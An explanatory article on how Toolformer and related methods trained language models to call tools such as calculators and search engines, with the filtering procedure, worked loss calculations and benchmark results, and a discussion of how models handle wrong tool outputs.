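# Toolformer and ToRA: how language models were trained to call tools while reasoning, and how reliable the results are

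## Why language models were given tools, and how a tool call works

Toolformer and ToRA are two methods for training a language model to use outside programs while it writes. The model can stop in the middle of a sentence or a solution, have a calculator, a search engine or a Python program do part of the work, and continue from the result. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues described Meta's method in *Toolformer* in February 2023, and a group from Tsinghua University and Microsoft published ToRA that September. Both methods raised accuracy but allowed a new kind of mistake, in which the model accepts a wrong result or discards a correct one. As of 2026, researchers are still testing when a model should doubt a tool's result and whether training has taught it to do so.

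### Why a model gets products and dates wrong

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works in tokens, short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The software around it picks one of the likely tokens, appends it, and the cycle repeats. Training sets those probabilities by means of the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. For a single token it is

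loss = −log p(the token that actually came next, given the text so far)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if it gave it 0.01. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

After "299 × 89 =", a language model produces digits that make a likely continuation, and nothing in this procedure carries out the multiplication. The training loss treats a wrong digit like any other improbable token, regardless of how far the number is from the true product. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, includes one model's answers to three such questions. The model wrote 26911 for 299 × 89, which is 26,611, and 24072 for 378 × 64, which is 24,192. It got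 952 × 76 right. Both wrong answers have the correct length, first two digits and last digit, so a reader could easily miss the errors.

Models do worse on longer numbers. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing any reasoning, but even frontier models can't solve five-digit ones this way. Models that reason at length before answering do much better, but *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that they used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for a single calculation that a pocket calculator could do.

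Language models also have trouble with facts that change, because their parameters reflect text from before some cut-off. Without a calendar, a model asked for today's date can only guess a likely one. Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel (2022), in *TALM*, asked a model what Wordle is. Without tools it answered "a word generator"; with a search engine it described the online game with five-letter words and six guesses. Schick and colleagues argue that making models larger can at best partly fix such problems.

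### One tool call from start to finish

A tool call is text that a model writes to make an outside program run. Toolformer gives a short example of a calculator call in a sentence about a test that 400 of 1400 participants passed.

1. The model writes "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or", then an opening bracket, the name of the calculator and the expression 400 / 1400.
2. The model writes an arrow. The software around the model treats the arrow as a signal and halts generation.
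3. The software sends the expression to the calculator, which returns 0.29.
4. The software inserts 0.29 and a closing bracket after the arrow.
5. Generation resumes, and the model writes "29%) passed the test."

The 0.29 is the tool output. Once inserted, it is text like the rest of the model's context, which is everything the model conditions its next prediction on. It makes "29%" far more probable, but the model can still write something else. How closely the next tokens follow a tool output depends on what the model learned to do with such text during training.

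### Reasoning in words, and reasoning in programs

A simpler remedy than a tool is to have the model write out its steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples before each question, and the models imitated their form, reasoning step by step in ordinary language before answering. This reasoning is called a chain of thought. For example, if Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the model writes that 2 cans of 3 make 6, that 5 + 6 = 11, and that the answer is 11. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, this method raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

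A language model still predicts the result of each sum in a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions by another Google model, LaMDA, and judged 46% of them almost correct, with only a miscalculation, a symbol in the wrong place or one missing step. Yet when they recomputed every equation with a calculator afterwards, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose only to 58.6%. GSM8K is a poor test of arithmetic, though, so the small gain doesn't show that arithmetic is a minor problem. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that such questions mix language understanding, planning and calculation, so nobody can tell from a score which of them failed. The numbers in GSM8K are also small, and about half of them are integers between 0 and 8.

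Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, tested the effect of larger numbers. They created GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. With chain of thought, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, solved 65.6% of the original questions but about 23% of the altered ones. In 16 of the 25 cases that the team read, the model's reasoning was nearly identical for the small and the large number, which suggests that arithmetic was the main cause of the errors. One question concerned a bumper-car rink with 75 cars, of which 12 were red in the original and 9,318,738 in the altered version. The model set up the same subtraction for both, but for the altered version it answered −55,828,829 yellow cars instead of −46,593,607, and it did not note that a rink cannot have a negative number of cars.

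PAL has the model write a Python program whose lines follow the steps of the solution. An interpreter runs the program once, and the result is the answer. If Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each, the program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names, multiplies, subtracts and returns 8. With this method, Codex scored 72.0% on GSM8K and about 61% on GSM-Hard. When Gao and colleagues had the model predict the program's result itself instead of running the code, accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 23.2%, so the gain came from running the code and not from the tidier program format.

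Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) introduced nearly the same method at about the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They argued that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has only about a half-percent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting fifty in a row right, whereas a Python loop gets all fifty right. The programs the model wrote could also call SymPy, a Python library that solves equations. Across eight sets of mathematical and financial questions, Codex scored about 12 percentage points higher with this method than with chain of thought.

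PAL and, for most questions, Program of Thoughts are program-only methods, in which the model writes code but never sees the output and so cannot question it. The PAL paper noted that one could run a program piece by piece and feed each result back to the model, but for simplicity it ran each program once, at the end. Program of Thoughts did feed results back on one multiple-choice dataset, where the model still had to turn a value such as 2.05 hours into a time of day. ToRA later made alternating between reasoning, code and output its standard format.

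### What earlier systems needed from people

Language models used tools before Toolformer and ToRA, but training them to do so took a good deal of human labour. For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired contractors to write 8,500 problems with solutions in plain language. Hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned model then added calculator annotations to the solutions, small expressions such as 4*2=8 inside double angle brackets. After fine-tuning on these solutions, OpenAI's models wrote their own annotations. When a model reached the equals sign in an annotation, a calculator computed the left-hand side and the software inserted the result, so the model could not replace it with its own prediction. If the expression caused an error or ran too long, the software skipped the calculator and the model predicted the digits. Bugs in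 the calculator lowered scores by less than one percentage point in most of the experiments.

WebGPT, also from OpenAI, answered questions using a text-only web browser, with commands to search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better. TALM, from Google, started with only 150 demonstrations of search for general-knowledge questions and about 2,000 formulas written by crowd workers for mathematical ones. The model then generated its own tool calls, and the team added those that led to a known correct answer to the training set. This method needs fewer demonstrations but still requires many questions with known answers. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey released in the same month as Toolformer, listed learning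 such skills without human annotation as an open research question. Toolformer attempted this with a handful of examples for each tool and a large body of ordinary text.

### The tests

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few sets of questions:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH: problems from high-school mathematics competitions, much harder than GSM8K.
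- SVAMP: 1,000 short word problems that vary the structure of simple arithmetic questions.
- ASDiv: about 2,300 word problems, selected for diversity.
- MAWPS: a collection of older word problems, many of which take only one or two steps.
- GSM-Hard: GSM8K with one large number in each question. Gao and colleagues obtained most of the answers by rerunning PAL's own programs with the new number, so the answer key leans on the method that scores best on it.
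- LAMA: short statements with a missing fact, such as a date or a place, for the model to complete.
- Open question-answering sets, such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA: factual questions with no passage to read the answer from. Those in Natural Questions come from real users' queries.

### Three ways a tool output can mislead

A tool's output can be misleading because the call was wrong, the program ran but solved the wrong problem, or the tool was faulty. A shop that sells 299 lamps at $89 each takes in 299 × 89 = $26,611.

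A tool call is wrong if it differs from what the model's reasoning requires. Suppose a model needs to multiply 299 by 89. If it writes the letter x for the multiplication sign, Python stops with a syntax error. If it swaps two digits and writes 299 * 98, Python returns 29,302 without reporting an error.

A program solves the wrong problem when it correctly implements reasoning that misreads the question. Suppose the question adds that customers returned nine lamps for a refund, but the model overlooks this and has Python multiply 299 by 89. Python returns 26,611, but the answer should be $25,810, the revenue from 290 lamps. Such mistakes remain even when an interpreter does all the arithmetic. Chen and colleagues tested their method on questions about financial tables and text, and examined 198 answers that had been marked wrong. The program had used the wrong values in 47% of them, the wrong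 logic in 33%, and both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all.

A faulty tool can return a wrong output even when the call is correct. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) imitated this with a calculator that changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. For the lamps, 26,611 could become 26,911, 266,611 or −26,611. Ordinary calculators and Python interpreters seldom behave this way. The risk is greater with search engines, whose index may lack the right page, and with tools that are themselves trained models, such as Toolformer's question-answering system. A working tool can also be too imprecise for the task. Toolformer's calculator rounds to two decimal places, so it gives 400/1400 as 0.29. That is precise enough for "29% passed", but multiplying it by 1400 to recover the number of people gives 406 instead of 400. Sun and colleagues allow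 for this by counting a deviation as critical only if it makes the final result worse.

A loud error is a tool failure that comes with a crash or an error message, like the syntax error above. The model can read the message and rewrite the call. A silent error is a wrong tool output that looks normal, such as 29,302 or 26,911. Malformed calls tend to cause loud errors, while faulty tools and well-formed calls with the wrong content mostly cause silent ones.

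Some silent errors are harder to catch than others. A negative total for lamps sold is impossible, and 266,611 is about ten times the rough estimate of 300 × 90 = 27,000. The output 26,911 is close to that estimate, and it ends in 1, as it should, since 9 × 9 = 81. A tighter bound exposes the error, because 299 × 89 must be less than 300 × 89, which is 26,700. For the refunded lamps, checking the multiplication would not help, because the multiplication is right. The model would have to go back to the question.

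## How Toolformer was trained

Schick and colleagues built Toolformer from GPT-J, a publicly available language model with 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of ordinary web pages. GPT-J first wrote tool calls into the pages. Software then ran the calls and discarded those whose outputs did not help GPT-J predict the next words on the page. Finally, the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the pages with the remaining calls inserted.

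Toolformer's filter uses only the text of the page, so the procedure needs no questions with known answers. TALM had kept a tool call if it led to a known correct answer, and ToRA later selected its training solutions by whether the final answer was correct. People contributed 18 short demonstrations, between two and five for each tool, and some rules for choosing suitable pages. The team argued that the calls people consider useful may not be the ones that help a model.

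### The five tools

A tool had to take text as input and return text, and the team had to be able to write a few demonstrations of its use. They chose five:

- A question-answering system. This is Atlas, a language model that looks up passages before it answers a short factual question. For the question of where the Knights of Columbus began, it returns "New Haven, Connecticut".
- A Wikipedia search engine. It ranks passages by the words they share with the search term and returns short snippets, from which the model has to pick out the relevant part.
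- A calculator. It adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides, and it rounds every result to two decimal places. If the expression is malformed, it returns nothing.
- A calendar. It takes no input and returns the current date.
- A translation system. This is NLLB, a model with 600 million parameters that covers 200 languages. It translates only into English, and a separate program detects the source language.

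Silent errors are most likely to come from the search engine and the two trained models, Atlas and NLLB. The team used a small version of Atlas to process the web pages and a larger one when testing the finished model, so GPT-J learned from the outputs of a weaker system than the one it later called.

### How GPT-J proposed the calls

The pages came from CCNet, a cleaned-up collection of web text. Calculations and translations aren't useful on most pages, so the team searched for pages where they might be. A page qualified for the calculator if it had three numbers close together, one of which was the result of an operation on the other two, or if a number followed an equals sign or a phrase such as "total of". The team also kept a random 1% of the pages that merely contained three numbers. Read literally, these rules give a sentence like the one about 400 of 1400 participants only that 1%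 chance, because 29 is not the exact result of any operation on 400 and 1400.

For translation, the team looked for paragraphs with a stretch of another language between English text. For the calendar, they needed a "current" date for each page, so they took it from the web address and dropped pages whose address had no date, which left about 18% of them.

GPT-J then received a prompt for each tool, consisting of an instruction, the demonstrations and the page. One demonstration for the question-answering system shows the sentence "Joe Biden was born in Scranton, Pennsylvania" first without calls, then with two calls added, a question about Biden's birthplace before "Scranton" and one about the state before "Pennsylvania". The demonstrations contain calls but not their outputs, which would not always have matched the text. In one calculator demonstration, 658,893 people are 11.4% of a national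 average of 5,763,868, and the call divides 658,893 by 11.4%, which gives about 5,779,763 because the percentage is rounded.

With this prompt, GPT-J in effect copies out the page and can open a call at any point. For each position i in the page x, the software reads off the probability that GPT-J would open a call there:

pᵢ = p(opening bracket of a call | prompt, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

By default, the software kept positions where pᵢ was above 0.05, but no more than the five most probable. At each of them GPT-J wrote up to five different calls. Calculator and translation calls were rare, so for those tools the team removed the probability threshold and allowed 20 positions with up to ten calls each, which raised the maximum per text from 25 calls to 200. The software discarded any call that GPT-J didn't end with a closing bracket.

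When GPT-J proposes calls, its prompt contains the whole page, including the text after each call. It can write 400 / 1400 because "29%" appears later on the page. A model writing new text can't see what comes next. For translation, the team removed calls whose phrase appeared on the page only after the call, since a model writing from left to right could not have made them.

The software then ran every call and recorded each output as a single piece of text. In their conference slides, Schick and colleagues show three questions that GPT-J might insert into "Pittsburgh is known as the Steel City". Atlas answers that Pittsburgh's other name is the Steel City, that it is in Pennsylvania, and that the second city in Pennsylvania is Pittsburgh. All three answers are true, but only the one about the name helps predict the end of the sentence.

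### The filter

To pick out such calls, the filter measures how well GPT-J predicts the words after the call with and without the tool output. Suppose a call stands just before token xᵢ, and let z be any text that the software places at the front of the page. The filter's loss is

L(z) = −[w₀ · log p(xᵢ | z, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) + w₁ · log p(xᵢ₊₁ | z, x₁ … xᵢ) + …]

This loss is the ordinary training loss summed over the tokens after the call, with a weight w on each. The weights are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, each divided by 3 so that they sum to 1, and zero from the sixth token on. A call therefore scores well only if its output helps the model predict the next five tokens.

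The software computes this loss with nothing in front of the page, with the call but no output, and with the call and its output. It then compares two quantities:

L_plus = L(call with its output)

L_minus = the smaller of L(nothing) and L(call without its output)

The filter keeps the call if L_minus − L_plus is at least a threshold, which is 1.0 by default and 0.5 for the calculator and the translation system.

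L_minus includes the call without its output because a question can reveal part of the answer. In the slides' example, which asks for Pittsburgh's other name, the loss on "the Steel City" is 2.5 without a call, 2.1 with the question alone and 0.8 with the question and its answer. The question alone lowers the loss by 0.4, and adding the answer lowers it by another 1.3. The filter uses only the second reduction, which is large enough to keep the call.

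During scoring, Toolformer puts the call at the start of the text because GPT-J had not yet seen text with calls in it, and an interruption in mid-sentence would have made its predictions worse for reasons unrelated to the tool. In the fine-tuning text, the call appears in the middle of the sentence.

### A worked example

The example sentence is "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", with the call 400 / 1400 placed just before "29". The table uses invented probabilities and an assumed division into tokens. The example also assumes that the expression 400 / 1400 doesn't help GPT-J without the result, so the loss is the same with no call as with a call that has no result.

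| Next token | Weight | Probability without output | Probability with output | Loss without output | Loss with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.333 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.304 | 0.170 |
| % | 0.267 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| ) | 0.200 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| passed | 0.133 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| the | 0.067 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Sum | 1 | | | 1.74 | 0.60 |

The output 0.29 changes only the probability of "29", so the terms for the other four tokens cancel. The gain is ln(0.6 / 0.02) / 3 = ln(30) / 3, or about 1.13, and the filter keeps the call under either threshold.

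Now suppose that GPT-J can roughly estimate 400 / 1400 from the expression alone, which raises the probability of "29" to 0.1. L_minus is the smaller of the two losses, so the gain is measured from 0.1 instead of 0.02. The gain is ln(6) / 3, or about 0.60, which passes the calculator's threshold of 0.5 but would fail the default of 1.0.

The call's position also matters. If GPT-J had placed it before "400 (or 29%)", the token "29" would be the fourth after the call, with a weight of 0.133. The same thirtyfold increase would then yield a gain of only 0.45, and the filter would reject the call.

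When a tool's output affects only the next token, a gain of 1.0, the default threshold, requires that token's probability to rise about twentyfold, since e³ ≈ 20. The calculator's threshold of 0.5 requires a factor of about 4.5. If GPT-J already gives the right token a probability above 5%, no tool output can reach the default threshold through that token alone, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Answers that span several tokens, such as a long name, can add up gains across them. In general, though, the filter is more likely to keep calls where GPT-J would have predicted badly by itself, which is also where GPT-J has the least knowledge to check an output against.

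### What was left, and the fine-tuning

The number of examples that passed the filter varied greatly between tools:

| Tool | Examples at threshold 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 2.0 | Threshold used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 51,987 | 18,526 | 5,135 | 1.0 |
| Wikipedia search | 207,241 | 60,974 | 13,944 | 1.0 |
| Calculator | 3,680 | 994 | 138 | 0.5 |
| Calendar | 61,811 | 20,587 | 3,007 | 1.0 |
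| Translation | 3,156 | 1,034 | 229 | 0.5 |

At the default threshold, the calculator would have had only 994 examples. Schick and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5, which gave 3,680 examples but accepted weaker evidence that the calculator's output had helped. They list the low yield as a limitation of the method, since more than a million documents gave only a few thousand useful calculator calls. They suggest repeating the procedure, with the fine-tuned model proposing the next round of calls.

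The software inserted each surviving call and its output into the page at the position where GPT-J had proposed it, and left the rest of the page unchanged. It dropped pages with no surviving calls. The team used at most 25,000 examples per tool, a limit that affected only the search engine. By these figures, the fine-tuning set had about 71,000 examples, about 5% of them for the calculator.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the augmented pages with the ordinary language-modeling loss, for up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples each. Every 500 steps they measured how well the model predicted 1,000 held-out pages, and they kept the version that did best. Because the calls appear inside normal text, this training teaches GPT-J when to open a call, what to write in it and how to continue after the output. It could not teach GPT-J to combine tools, because the software generated the calls for each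 tool separately and no example passes one tool's output to another.

### Calls the filter kept and rejected

The paper lists ten calls, each with its score and the team's judgement of whether it was useful. The last column below shows the result of applying each tool's threshold.

| Text on the page | Call and output | Score | Useful? | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A church window in Middleton, said to be Britain's oldest war memorial | Search for "War memorial Flodden": a passage on the window and Sir Richard Assheton, who had it built | 5.49 | Yes | Yes |
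| Open on Friday, March 10 | Calendar: Thursday, March 9, 2017 | 2.11 | Yes | Yes |
| The Nile is 6,853 kilometers long | Question about its length: 6,853 km | 2.08 | Yes | Yes |
| Venus, at 735 K and not 499 K, is 1.47 times hotter than it should be | 735 / 499: 1.47 | 1.59 | Yes | Yes |
| "Catch this fast train to success!" | Search for "Fast train success": a passage about a rock band's single | 0.92 | No | No |
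| A Portuguese heading about schools in Jersey | Translation: The Best Schools in Jersey | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Pictures from the Easter Egg Hunt | Calendar: Friday, April 19, 2013 | 0.33 | Yes | No |
| 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive; of them, 65% had a heart condition | 85 / 23: 3.70 | −0.02 | No | No |
| A fire drill at Disneyland | Calendar: Saturday, June 25, 2011 | −0.41 | No | No |
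| "The last time I was with him" | "Who was last time I was with?": The Last Time | −1.23 | No | No |

A negative score means that GPT-J predicted the page better without the output. With the thresholds applied, the filter keeps five of the ten calls, all useful, and rejects one useful call, the calendar call about Easter. This is good agreement, but the team picked these examples to illustrate the range of scores, so they can't be used to estimate the filter's error rate on the full set.

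The team gives the search for "Fast train success" as an example of a useless call that still improved the predictions. The search returned a passage unrelated to the advertisement on the page, but the passage's words made GPT-J better at predicting the advertisement's next line. The call scored 0.92, just below the threshold of 1.0 for search engine calls, so it would not have reached the fine-tuning set.

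### Helpful is not the same as true

The filter tests whether a tool output helps GPT-J predict the words that follow on a web page, and no step in the pipeline checks whether the output is true. Schick and colleagues illustrate this in the published version of the paper with another question about Pittsburgh. Atlas correctly answers that the city is in the United States, but the filter rejects the call because the next words are "the Steel City". The calculation 85 / 23 = 3.70 is also correct, but it fails because GPT-J should have divided 85 by 0.23 to find the total number of patients, about 370. Even that total would probably not have helped, because the text goes on to a different percentage.

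False outputs can pass the filter in the same way. If a page repeats a popular myth and Atlas returns the same myth, the output makes the page easier to predict, so the filter keeps the call. If the page about the Nile had given its length as 6,650 kilometres, another common figure, the filter would probably have rejected Atlas's answer of 6,853, whichever length is right.

Agreement with a web page is still some evidence that an output is true. Two sources rarely give the same specific figure, such as 6,853, through separate mistakes, although the page and Atlas may both have taken it from Wikipedia. The filter also removes many obvious tool errors. If the calculator had returned 0.92 for 400 / 1400, that output would not have made "29" more likely, and the filter would have discarded the call.

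The filter removes nearly all the examples that could teach GPT-J when to doubt a tool. In such examples, the tool's output is wrong but the text continues correctly anyway. The filter discards them because a wrong output seldom helps to predict a correct continuation. In most of the remaining examples, the output was worth following, so fine-tuning on them trains GPT-J to rely on tool outputs and gives it little practice in rejecting them.

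*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) later used the same measure to train models to reason. The model writes a short chain of thought before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is the log-probability of the actual next token given the thought, minus its log-probability without the thought according to a slightly older copy of the model. Like Toolformer's filter, this needs no answer key. Average accuracy on eight mathematics and science tests rose from 30.3% to 36.0% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with 30.9% after ordinary further training on the same text. Training for better prediction can thus raise accuracy on questions with known answers, but a false thought gets the same reward as a true one if it makes the next token equally likely.

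### Whether leftover noise teaches caution

Schick and colleagues wrote that some of the useless calls that slip through can be useful, because they force the fine-tuned model "to not always blindly follow the results of each call it makes." The paper reports no test of this, which would involve giving wrong tool outputs to models fine-tuned with and without the noisy calls and comparing how they respond.

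The filter's rule makes the remark doubtful. Every call in the fine-tuning set had an output that lowered GPT-J's loss by at least the threshold, so even an irrelevant output helped GPT-J predict the text. The model may instead have learned from these examples to use an output without copying it. In the calendar example, the output is Thursday, March 9, and the page continues with March 10.

Two later studies added noise on purpose, and both found that it helped. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, to answer questions using search results. During training, each question or step of a question came with the best search result, a low-ranked one or a passage retrieved for a different question, with equal probability. The training target was always the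 correct answer, so the loss rewarded the model for ignoring useless passages. Training on about 1,000 questions was enough for the model to do about as well with random passages as a model fine-tuned without any passages. Training only on the best search results gave much less protection. However, the noise in this experiment was irrelevant text, which is easier to dismiss than a plausible wrong answer.

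Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, also trained models with wrong answers from tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In some attempts, they replaced tool outputs with error messages, cut them short, padded them with unnecessary detail or put incorrect information in them. Training began without noise, and they added it to more attempts as the model learned to cope, up to half of the total. On customer-service, delivery and travel tasks with similar disturbances, models with 8 and 32 billion parameters completed 1 to 7 percentage points more tasks than models trained by the same algorithm without noise. The training also made the users' instructions vague or contradictory, so these scores do not show how much the models gained from incorrect tool outputs alone.

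## What Toolformer gained, and when it called its tools

Schick and colleagues tested Toolformer on missing facts, arithmetic word problems, open questions, questions in six foreign languages, and dates. Toolformer scored 24 to 34 percentage points higher than plain GPT-J on arithmetic, 7 to 22 points higher on facts, and 5 to 8 points higher on open questions. The results on foreign languages and dates were mixed. The scores depended partly on a rule, added for the tests, that made the model call a tool for almost every question. In later experiments, models without tools did much better when given worked examples, and adding tools then helped little.

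### The test conditions

All the tests were zero-shot, which means that the prompt states the task but gives no worked examples. For an arithmetic problem, the prompt was simply the problem followed by "The answer is". Earlier systems such as PAL had received examples of the same kind of problem, which also showed them how to use the tool. The team wanted to see whether Toolformer would choose a suitable tool without such hints. They compared it with five other models:

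- GPT-J, with no further training.
- GPT-J + CC, which the team fine-tuned on the web pages without tool calls, to measure the effect of the extra text alone.
- Toolformer with calls off. The software sets the probability of opening a call to zero.
- OPT, a Meta model with 66 billion parameters, about ten times as many as GPT-J.
- GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, in its original version, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions.

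Scoring was lenient because the prompts included no examples of what form the answer should take. When a model had to fill in a missing fact, its output counted as correct if the right word was among the first five. For open questions, the right answer had to appear in the first 20 words. For arithmetic, the first number in the output was scored, or the first number after an equals sign if the model wrote an equation. The same rules applied to every model. The arithmetic prompt and scoring left little room for a chain of thought, since a number mentioned early in the reasoning could count as the answer.

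The team also withheld tools that would have made a test too easy. The statements in LAMA come from Wikipedia, so Toolformer could not use its Wikipedia search engine there. It could not use Atlas on the open questions, because Atlas had been trained on Natural Questions.

### The scores

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. SQuAD, Google-RE and T-REx are parts of LAMA. OPT scored below Toolformer on every test listed.

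| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J + CC | Toolformer, calls off | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts) | 17.8 | 19.2 | 22.1 | 33.8 | 26.8 |
| Google-RE (facts) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 11.5 | 7.0 |
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 33.2 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 9.6 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 5.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic) | 9.9 | 9.3 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
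| WebQuestions (open) | 18.5 | 18.4 | 18.9 | 26.3 | 29.0 |
| Natural Questions (open) | 12.8 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA (open) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| TempLAMA (changing facts) | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 15.5 |
| Dateset (dates) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |

Toolformer improved most on arithmetic, where it scored an average of 30.4 points higher than GPT-J across the three sets, according to *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of tool use. A single calculator call can contain a whole expression, such as 27 + 4 * 2, so it is often enough for problems this short.

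On LAMA, Toolformer sent almost every question to Atlas. Toolformer only phrased the question and continued from the reply, so its score depends heavily on how good Atlas is. The team did not report how Atlas would have scored alone.

Toolformer answered open-domain questions better than GPT-J but worse than GPT-3. Schick and colleagues attribute the gap with GPT-3 to the simple search engine, which often returned passages that clearly did not match the query, and to the model's inability to rephrase a search or look through several results. The tool calls themselves added only 2.1 points on TriviaQA.

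*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) expresses such gains as the extra training computation that would have produced the same score. By this measure, using tools was equivalent to more than 20 times GPT-J's training computation on the tasks where Toolformer outscored GPT-3, and about 7 times on open questions, where it outscored only OPT. Tools gave no gain on translation. These estimates come from zero-shot tests, in which GPT-3 solved only 14.0% of ASDiv.

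In the foreign-language test, MLQA, the model gets an English paragraph and a question in another language. Toolformer beat GPT-J in Spanish (20.6% against 15.2%) and Vietnamese (10.6% against 8.2%), and by 0.1 points in Hindi. It did worse in German (13.5% against 16.5%), Chinese (16.8% against 18.2%) and Arabic (3.7% against 8.2%). Schick and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the further training on web pages, which also lowered GPT-J + CC's scores in several languages. Translation calls helped in all six languages, but by at most 1.8 points. GPT-J scored 23% to 27% when the questions were in English, so better translation could have raised the scores much more.

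Toolformer improved on the two date tests for different reasons. TempLAMA asks about facts that change, such as which team a footballer plays for. Toolformer called the calendar for only 0.2% of these questions, and its small gain came from Atlas and the search engine. The best approach would be to get the date from the calendar and then include it in a question to Atlas, but that takes two calls.

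Dateset consists of questions the team built from templates, such as "How many days ago was August 14, 2020?" Each question has its own randomly chosen "current" date, which the model can learn only from the calendar. Toolformer called the calendar for 54.8% of the questions and answered 27.3% correctly, compared with 3.9% for GPT-J. The calendar gave only the current date, so Toolformer still had to count the days. Many questions needed little counting, though, since 4,000 of the 9,400 were about the current date or a day within two days of it.

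### What remained with the calls off

Even without tools, Toolformer solved 14.8% of ASDiv and 15.0% of MAWPS, compared with 7.5% and 9.9% for GPT-J. Schick and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on many examples of calls and their results improved the model's own arithmetic. The choice of pages may also have helped, because Toolformer trained only on pages where at least one call had passed the filter, and the pages with calculator calls contain many sums. GPT-J + CC trained on the web collection without this selection, so comparing Toolformer with it cannot separate the two explanations.

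Most of Toolformer's gain in arithmetic came from its tool calls. On ASDiv, fine-tuning alone added 7.3 points and the calls added another 25.6. On SVAMP, fine-tuning alone added 1.1 points and the calls another 23.1.

The team checked whether the training had damaged the model's ordinary text prediction by measuring perplexity, which is derived from the average loss and is better when lower. With tool calls turned off, Toolformer's perplexity was 10.3 on Wikipedia text and 10.5 on unseen web pages, the same as GPT-J + CC's. GPT-J's was 9.9 and 10.6. Adding calls to the training pages therefore had no measurable effect on perplexity beyond that of the web text.

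The team repeated the method on four smaller models from OpenAI's GPT-2 family, with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters. Tools made little difference below about 775 million parameters, except for the search engine, which the team thinks is easier to use.

### A rule that starts a call almost every time

In such tests, a model usually writes by greedy decoding, which means always picking the most likely next token. Under that rule, Toolformer would start a call only when the token that opens a call was the most likely one. The team instead started a call whenever that token was among the ten most likely, even if its probability was only 1%. The software checked this at every token of the answer, so the model had many chances to start a call. The team allowed at most one call per question to keep the model from calling tools in an endless loop.

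With this rule, Toolformer called Atlas for 98.1% of the LAMA statements, the calculator for 97.9% of the arithmetic problems and the search engine for 99.3% of the open questions. It made no call for 1.2% of the LAMA statements. The rule largely determined whether the model called a tool, though it had learned in training which one to use.

The team varied the rule on T-REx and WebQuestions. The T-REx results, in percent, were:

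| A call starts if the opening token is | Statements with a call | Correct, all | Correct, with a call | Correct, without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never allowed | 0 | 34.9 | – | 34.9 |
| the likeliest | 40.3 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 44.3 |
| among the 3 likeliest | 82.8 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| among the 10 likeliest | 98.1 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 22.5 |

Under the strictest rule that allowed calls, the model tended to call on the statements it would otherwise have got wrong. It completed 44.3% of the others correctly without help, well above its average of 34.9% with calls off. Its unaided accuracy on the statements where it did call follows from these figures:

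(34.9 − 0.597 × 44.3) / 0.403 ≈ 21%

With the calls, it got 53.0% of those statements right. Schick and colleagues describe the model as calibrated to some extent, meaning that it tended to call tools where it was weak without them. This may come from the loss filter, which mostly kept calls where GPT-J had predicted the text badly by itself.

This calibration disappeared under the looser rules. When Toolformer made a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely next tokens, it completed few statements without a tool, and only 22.5% of those correctly.

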